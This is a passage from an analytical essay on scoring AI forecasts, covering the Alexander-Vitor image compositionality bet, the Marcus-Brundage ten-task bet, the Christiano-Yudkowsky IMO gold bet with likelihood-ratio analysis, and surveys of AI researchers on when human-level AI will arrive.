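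Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the same kinds of mistake mattered more than the particular examples, and that he and Davis could still produce them easily. Davis also noticed that Alexander had retested only questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not have detected any answers that had got worse. This is a serious problem when a program's answers vary from one run to the next. A model that gets each question right half the time will get about half of its old failures right on a second attempt without having improved. When Davis ran his and Marcus's full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had got worse.

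In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all fifteen questions correctly. By then the questions had been on the internet for years, so they may have been in its training data. One reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation.

Marcus had offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. They disagreed about whether the failures were evidence of a missing ability. Alexander asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a child doesn't lack some part of the brain that adults have, so weak reasoning can be an early stage of good reasoning. One child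 is a tiny sample, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact score.

Alexander also gave probabilities for claims much closer to the real dispute. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He was 90% confident that AGI, when it came, would develop from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% confident that it would need no further major change of approach.

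### The terms

The bet with Vitor was narrower. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image program that either of them could use, and they would give it five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
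- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The program would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was "correct in every particular". Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed.

The stake was almost certainly $100. Alexander, who was a party to the bet, quotes its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Under those terms the loser pays $100, and he ends the post by telling Vitor to pay that sum. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI systems, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000. Equal stakes show little about how confident each side was, because Alexander only had to think his chance of winning was above 50% and Vitor that it was below.

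Allowing ten tries per prompt made the test much easier. If a program drew each scene correctly one time in ten, and its attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts, enough to win Alexander the bet, would be about 77%.

### Three years of tests

| Date | Program | Prompts met | Who judged |
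| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander first declared victory in September 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts through Imagen, and Alexander thought it had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it was wearing a hat.

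Many readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked ten of the company's raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the llama, because some thought the object near its tail was a globe, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the bet should continue. In a separate comparison, raters who didn't know which program had drawn each picture preferred DALL-E 2's on two of the five prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim.

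Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, added that five prompts were far too few, and that Alexander had tried several programs and celebrated the best result. The bet's terms allowed Alexander to pick the best program, but doing so was a good reason not to draw general conclusions from the result. Marcus preferred Winoground, a test of 1,600 items in which a system must match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, and none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance.

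Chen's team tested again in January 2024. DALL-E 3 got the cat and the farmer right, but the llama still had no bell on its tail, the raven had no key, and the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox. The result surprised forecasters. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a community forecast of 90% for a win by the end of 2023, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Forecasters had to predict both how good the pictures would get and how strictly Chen would judge them.

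By Alexander's count, Imagen 3 reached the required three in December 2024. He couldn't contact Chen to confirm it, and after his earlier embarrassment he let the bet run to its end.

On 1 June 2025 a reader gave the prompts to ChatGPT 4o, and it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This was much better than the bet required. A program that got each prompt right one time in ten would have had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing the same.

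Vitor conceded, but complained about Alexander's conduct. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* records that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the programs, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

### What the win left open

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but objected to the opening line of Alexander's post, which described it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The terms didn't require mastery. Marcus argued that success on five prompts that had been public online for three years didn't show a general ability. He had said much the same in 2022, so he didn't invent the argument after the bet was lost.

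He also reported that 4o had recently failed four times in a row when he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, he had written that Google's newer Imagen 4 still failed all four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut.

Alexander replied that 4o also handled new prompts of about the same difficulty, citing a reader's tests in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The reader used altered versions of Marcus's 2022 examples. 4o correctly stacked a purple sphere, a red block and a blue cube, and it drew a horse riding a cowboy, but it made many errors with a woman writing left-handed and wearing a watch that showed 3:20. Marcus himself found that 4o could handle a new prompt about a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a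 red basketball resting on it. So memorising the five prompts can't fully explain 4o's success, but its ability was still unreliable.

The reader suggested that some of the remaining errors came from drawing rather than understanding. Image programs nearly always show watches at 10:10, as advertisements do. When the reader asked for a watch as drawing code instead of a picture, the hands were still wrong, but they no longer pointed to 10:10. In 2022, Marcus had used similar reasoning to argue that Imagen's problem was understanding rather than drawing, because it could draw the horse on the astronaut but didn't do so when given the ordinary wording.

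Both men could keep finding evidence for their views because a program that usually draws short descriptions correctly can still fail on longer ones. Suppose it gets each detail of a scene right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will draw a scene with four details correctly about 81% of the time, but one with twelve details only about 54% of the time. Raising the rate to 99% brings the longer prompt up to 89%, but a critic can then write an even longer one. Alexander himself found that 4o failed on a prompt for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

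The result refuted Vitor's linking premise, at least for scenes of this size. Vitor had expected the failures to last until something close to human-level AI arrived, but they ended sooner. Either image programs had acquired enough of a model of the world without reaching that level, or the prompts had never required one. The bet can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether larger models or new designs fixed the failures, because its terms allowed any kind of image program.

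Marcus's premise that programs of this kind will keep failing on unfamiliar combinations survived the bet. In July 2025 he predicted that clear failures would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027, and he attributed them to built-in limits of large language models. A dated prediction is more useful than a claim of a limit in principle like Dreyfus's, but "easy to find" needs resolution criteria. The two sides would have to agree on how long the critic may search, how complicated a prompt may be, and whether a competent human illustrator must be able to satisfy it.

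### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus had already made a harder kind of bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, sets out ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On those stakes alone, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to gain. But both promised to donate their own amounts whoever won, so losing would change little for Brundage except who chooses the charity. In early January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

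The tasks are much broader than five fixed prompts, so nobody can pass by memorising them. A panel that both men accept will judge the bet, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten completely separate systems would not count. The bet has just over a year left, so the positions below are estimates, not rulings.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
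| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Partly shown |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Likely |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of newspaper quality without obvious invented facts | Depends on the error rate allowed |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Depends on the error rate allowed |
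| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close, but reliability is uncertain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Depends on the judges' taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
| Convert proofs from ordinary mathematical writing into a form a computer can check | Likely |

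AI has only partly shown that it can understand films. Google's Gemini was already answering questions about videos on YouTube in 2025, but knowing when to laugh is harder. The evidence on games is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. For code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says AI can often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. But it also expects that the tasks AI can do with 90% reliability are far shorter than those it can do half the time, and the bet requires reliability.

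AI has progressed fastest in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) mentions AI proving dozens of theorems by that summer. This makes the proof-conversion task look likely, especially since Marcus and Brundage made its test easier. AI must convert the proofs in all 20 papers, but only proofs that rely on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that take only a little reading beyond them. Brundage could also cite this progress for the task on discoveries, if the judges accept mathematics as science.

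Even if AI does the other seven tasks, Brundage loses unless it also does one of the three that call for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Very few people could do any of these three, so Marcus could win even if a system matched most people at most cognitive work.

The judges will also have to decide what several of the tasks mean. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. When the year ended, he counted this as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)". Although he was one of the two people who wrote the tasks, he was unsure whether any system had solved even one.

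## The Mathematical Olympiad bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, bet on whether an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, by 2025. They staked no money but made their probabilities public, whereas the stakes in the image bet were little guide to how confident either side was. Because both men gave a number, anyone can calculate how far the result should move a person who was undecided between them.

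### Gradual progress or sudden jumps

Christiano expects AI to improve continuously. He thinks weaker systems will already be changing the economy before anyone builds a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, so people will have warning. Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, expects sharper jumps. He thinks machines might go from making little apparent progress in a field to mastering it within a year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the background to the dispute, a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would transform the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

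In a 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that the two sides mainly disagree about what will happen before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from today. But if the disagreement is about the years before superintelligence, some of it should be testable before it arrives.

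Christiano and Yudkowsky found this very difficult. In the autumn of 2021 they were still arguing over individual research results, according to a transcript of their discussions. Yudkowsky thought one result was "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. He thought another, a program called EfficientZero that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, might falsify that view outright. Without odds stated beforehand, they had no agreed way to judge how much either result counted.

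Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, when the winnings would be of little use. Christiano didn't expect $10 trillion training runs until after people had faced the main dangers of AI, so the two didn't really disagree about that event. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but found nothing that would resolve in time.

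The disagreement is hard to test partly because Yudkowsky thinks the future is hard to predict. He said he had few forecasts above 75% that weren't obvious to everyone. Someone who spreads probability over many outcomes does better when something surprising happens and slightly worse each time it doesn't, so one question will rarely count much against his theory.

### The odds

IMO contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems a day. They write out full proofs, which judges mark out of seven, and roughly the top 8% win gold. In Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the February 2022 post that set out the bet, the chance of an AI winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 was 8% for Christiano and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano later wrote that he would treat the second figure as exactly 16%. (Skilled forecasters in a tournament that year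 thought it even less likely than Christiano did.)

The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence in *bits*. One bit doubles the odds, and two bits quadruple them.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 16/8 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky | 1 |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 92/84 ≈ 1.10 in favour of Christiano | 0.13 |

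A reader who began by trusting the two men equally would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67%, after a gold medal. After four years without one, the reader's trust in Christiano would rise only from 50% to 52%. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so its absence would have been weak evidence against either.

This also made the bet unlikely to be informative. If 16% was the right probability, the average movement towards Yudkowsky would be 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. It would take about twenty separate bets like this to expect one bit of evidence. If one man had said two thirds and the other one third, either outcome would have provided a full bit. Christiano said he would have liked to be closer to 50%, with Yudkowsky taking the more unusual position, and that a bigger set of bets would have been better.

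### How Christiano planned to update

Before the result, Christiano also wrote down how it would change his other beliefs, which Popper would have approved of. A gold medal might raise his probability of *transformative AI* by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a *hard takeoff*, a very rapid rise to superintelligence, from 30% to 50%.

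In odds, the first change is a factor of 2 and the second a factor of about 2.3. Combined with his overall figure of 8%, the second implies that he gave an AI about a 13% chance of gold if a hard takeoff was coming, and about 6% if it wasn't. So he thought gold was unlikely either way, and saw only a modest connection between the contest and the larger dispute.

Christiano gave several reasons for not drawing broader conclusions from the forecast. It mostly tested his intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His theory predicts smooth progress mainly where many people are already investing heavily. That wasn't true of theorem proving in 2022, so even a sudden success there would hardly contradict the theory. He and Yudkowsky were also hopeful about similar methods.

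Christiano's 8% estimate was only loosely connected to the theory. He first put the chance at under 4%, then looked through old Olympiad papers and found that in some years a contestant could win gold with only four of the six problems. This led him to double his estimate within a week, without any news about AI. His new estimate differed from Yudkowsky's by the same factor of two.

Christiano first suggested that someone who had given the two men equal weight should, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, given how little work either man had put into the question. Christiano agreed that his suggestion was too strong as general advice. The ratio compares two sets of guesses, each made in a few hours, but most readers want to know which man has the better theory of AI.

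### Writing the rules, then settling

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a second program for geometry solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language. The programs then took up to three days, so they would have exceeded the contest's time limits even if they had scored one more point.

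After this near miss, Christiano used Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, to set out how he would judge a company's result in the 2025 contest. The company had to finish building its system before the contest and keep to the students' time limits. It had to submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. It could mark its own answers, as long as the marking looked defensible.

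The deadline was ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's prediction was about an AI built before the contest. Traders on Manifold argued about whether a new OpenAI model could settle the question by solving the 2024 paper, if it had never seen the problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest counted. He added that it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on an attempt later that year, but that they would then have been predicting different events. He would have given the looser version a 10% chance, which would have reduced the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.6.

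In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. Each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, and the contest's own graders marked Google's. The IMO's president cautioned that organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped (AFP, 2025). Christiano's rules had allowed for taking a company's word on such things, and he confirmed the result. Manifold's market resolved to YES.

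Other markets on similar-sounding questions went differently. Both labs had used experimental models that weren't open to the public, so Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to NO. The betting site Polymarket tied its version to two prize challenges with their own rules. The trades in Struct's *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* priced "Yes" at a tenth of a cent, so traders evidently didn't expect the labs' scores to count. Manifold had earlier closed a cash-prize version of its own market because the resolution criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes.

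Yudkowsky won his one bit, but he was far from predicting the result, since he had only committed to a probability of 16%. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Christiano did better on a second prediction. He had given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. Under the rule he had set for identifying that problem, it was problem 6 in 2025, which neither lab's AI solved. Christiano thought this question was closer to his actual view that the hardest Olympiad problems are very hard for machines. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't calculate a ratio.

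### Did the medal reveal a new ability?

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal provided little evidence about progress because of how hard the problems happened to be. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
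| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO paper usually has two hard problems. The 2025 paper had one extremely hard problem and five that were easy or medium by Olympiad standards. Only one other paper since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below for difficulty. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google reported that a language model had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. The result therefore showed only that the new models' ability was between 25 and 50 on this scale, which people could have guessed in June.

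The proofs didn't look especially creative. Problem 3 can be solved by trying the obvious substitutions. In problem 1, a person can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and can explain this in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a gap, in ordinary mathematical prose that no program could check automatically.

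Epoch AI had published its expectations before the contest, and they show that this was mostly not an excuse invented later. It had called medals "a fickle metric" and said that gold for a language model would mean better proof-writing, with limited wider relevance. But it had also put only a 5% chance on a language model either solving problem 3 or 6 or finding a creative solution, and had said that solving one of those two problems would be a leap forward in writing proofs. Two models then solved problem 3. Epoch AI's defence is that this problem 3 was unusually easy, and the human scores support that. Still, the forecast had the same weakness as the bet, because a problem's place on the paper, like the colour of a medal, is only a rough guide to difficulty.

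This argument seems right about what the contest added to the evidence available that spring. But Christiano's planned update started from February 2022, when OpenAI had just announced a program that could solve two adapted IMO problems. The distance from there to 35 points is large even if the last step was small, and someone who had followed the field should have made most of the update before July 2025. Christiano said before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also said in 2022 that a weaker result, gold in only some years and without the hardest problem, would move him in the same direction but less far, and the weaker result is what occurred.

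### Was it a jump?

The bet was about when an AI would win gold, which could happen early whether progress was smooth or sudden. There is evidence for both. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that three people produced OpenAI's result in a two-month sprint. Noam Brown, one of the three, said it surprised many researchers inside the company. But the silver-medal score a year earlier had been a clear warning. On a public forecasting question about when an AI would win gold, the median answer had moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and to 2026 by July 2024.

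A forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, argued that the result fitted an existing trend. The research group METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 20 minutes at 80% success. The post assumed nine months of further progress inside the labs, with the horizon doubling every three months, which gives 160 minutes. This is longer than the average of 90 minutes that IMO contestants have per problem.

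One objection in reply was that people can adjust a calculation after the fact to show that a result "was predictable". This calculation is sensitive to such adjustments. It used a three-month doubling time, which was a guess that AI would improve faster at mathematics than at other work. With the seven-month doubling time that METR had reported as the long-run average, it gives 49 minutes, which makes a gold medal look premature. The calculation would have been decent evidence for continuity if the trend's supporters had published it in June with the three-month doubling time.

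A side bet that Christiano suggested in 2021 would have tested their real disagreement more directly. He thought that if an AI won gold, there was only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected machines to quickly surpass the human level, might say 50%. The AI solved five. If Yudkowsky had accepted the 50% figure, Christiano would have given an 80% chance to a gold medal AI solving fewer than six, against Yudkowsky's 50%. That would have favoured Christiano by about 0.7 bits, which is most of what Yudkowsky gained from the medal.

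In July 2026 Huawei and RedNote, a Chinese social media company, each announced that its AI had earned a perfect score on that year's paper, including the sixth problem. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. RedNote said that it had allowed no human intervention and that the organisers had graded its answers. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all of them. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) notes that the best AI scores a year earlier had been 35.

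The top AI scores for 2024, 2025 and 2026 are therefore 28, 35 and 42. They shouldn't be counted as support for Christiano just because they form a straight line. Each step is a single problem, the exams varied in difficulty, and the 2024 system was specialised and had days to work. The maximum score is 42, so a model that barely solved the last problem would score the same as one that solved every problem easily.

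The speed is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that both theories allow for it. Models went from two adapted problems to a perfect score in under five years, the sort of progress Yudkowsky said wouldn't surprise him. But Christiano had said in advance that a neglected field could move quickly once companies invested in it, and they did. To test the theories against each other, the two men would have to give odds on the size of the jumps, such as the largest gain any single new model will make on a fixed set of graded problems. Mathematics is no longer a neglected field, so Christiano's theory now makes firmer predictions about it than it did in 2022. The Olympiad can't test those predictions, because models from at least six companies already solve every problem.

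## Surveys of AI researchers and the definition of general intelligence

Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle their bet because the Olympiad has a date, fixed problems and a marking scheme. Forecasts of AGI have nothing comparable, and most haven't come due. Some researchers have therefore collected large numbers of forecasts to see whether people who work on AI agree with one another, and whether their forecasts differ from other people's.

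### The database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions that they used again in their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, an AI research group, had compiled it by searching the literature from the 1950s onwards. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 timeline predictions to a single date, which took some judgement. For example, one author had predicted an "Omega point" for 2040, and a reader has to work out what would count as one.

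Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. Their data supported the belief that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away, but not the belief that people predict it will arrive just before their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data recorded how each person had reached the prediction, not whether they were an expert. One of the eight options was "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. This label applied to 62 of the 95 predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala had reported exactly 62 experts and 33 non-experts. They agreed that they had made a mistake.

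Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by profession:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The finding that experts are indistinguishable from everyone else therefore no longer holds. The near-identical spreads of 26 and 27 years in the 2014 paper presumably don't hold either, because it used the same database. The findings that predictors disagree widely and that dates a couple of decades away are popular still hold, because neither depends on who counts as an expert.

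A difference between groups still doesn't show that one is better informed. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that career. The database can't distinguish between these explanations until AGI arrives.

### Asking researchers directly

Collections of published predictions are also biased toward striking ones, because people are more likely to publish those. Surveys reduce this bias by asking people who haven't volunteered a prediction. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years, and by most definitions they were right.

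Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom were leading AI experts, and that the largest group was 72 people from a conference on AGI. People from AGI conferences tend to give early dates, as in Armstrong's table.

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error, runs the best-known series of surveys with colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. They survey people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whatever their speciality. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted answered. About 740 people answered in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey,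 for which the team emailed about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The team kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied.

It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, have since surveyed more than 4,000, though mainly about their attitudes. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how researchers would answer a given question, but it doesn't make their answers more accurate.

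Grace and colleagues combined the answers in four steps:

1. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080.
2. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points, which gave that person a probability for every year.
3. For each year, they averaged everyone's probabilities.
4. The year in which the average reached 50% became the headline date.

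The headline date is therefore not a typical respondent's answer, and it can mislead when opinion is divided. Suppose half the respondents are almost certain that something will happen by 2100 and the other half are almost certain that it won't. Their average probability is 50%, so 2100 becomes the group's date, even though none of them thinks the odds are even.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

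The 2023 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about *full automation of labour*, which exists when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the survey asked people to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

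In all three surveys, the forecasts for full automation were later than those for HLMI. Yet full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
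| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the averaging method isn't its main cause. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents who had to give a probability for a fixed number of years ahead, the median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years.

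Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question on full automation followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer to that request was computing and mathematics, which includes the respondents' own occupation. Thinking about hard cases may have led respondents to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

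The last possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption and gave a date for when machines would replace everyone. This is quite plausible, because careful readers have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although respondents were told to leave deployment out.

Opinion on full automation is also polarised. Adamczewski found that answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The 2116 date therefore resembles the example above, in which two confident camps produce an average that neither believes. When he reran the original method, the group's probability of full automation didn't reach 80% until 2843.

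A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated how likely an event was by a given year, and the other half estimated the year in which it would reach a given probability. Both questions should produce the same curve, but for HLMI the 50% point was 34 years away with the first and 17 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they had no way of knowing which was more accurate.

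By contrast, an easier definition made almost no difference to the predicted date, though it should have brought it forward. In a 2019 survey, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, lowered the bar from every task to more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and from beating human workers in general to beating the median person paid to do the task. The predicted date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter definition in the 2016 survey, analysed in the same way. They also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the original question again. That group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

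All this suggests that most respondents have no worked-out view of when AGI will arrive, and that they come up with a number when asked. Scott Alexander, who made the image bet, argues this in an essay on the surveys. He points out that many of them invented a new vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have considered the question in those terms. If a respondent would give much the same number whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred, the number has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

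Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions and using the median respondent's probability for each year. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is surely right that people should report a range. Respondents disagreed much more than this range shows. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Combining the questions also doesn't show which of them respondents had understood.

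Comparisons between years are more useful than the forecast dates themselves, because the wording of the question stays the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. So researchers reacted to events, but the surveys can't show whether they reacted enough.

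### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can score the 2047 date yet. But Grace and colleagues also asked about narrower milestones, and some of these have now happened. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers on 32 milestones with what AI had done by 2023. Some of his results were:

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | When it happened, by Alexander's count |
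| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
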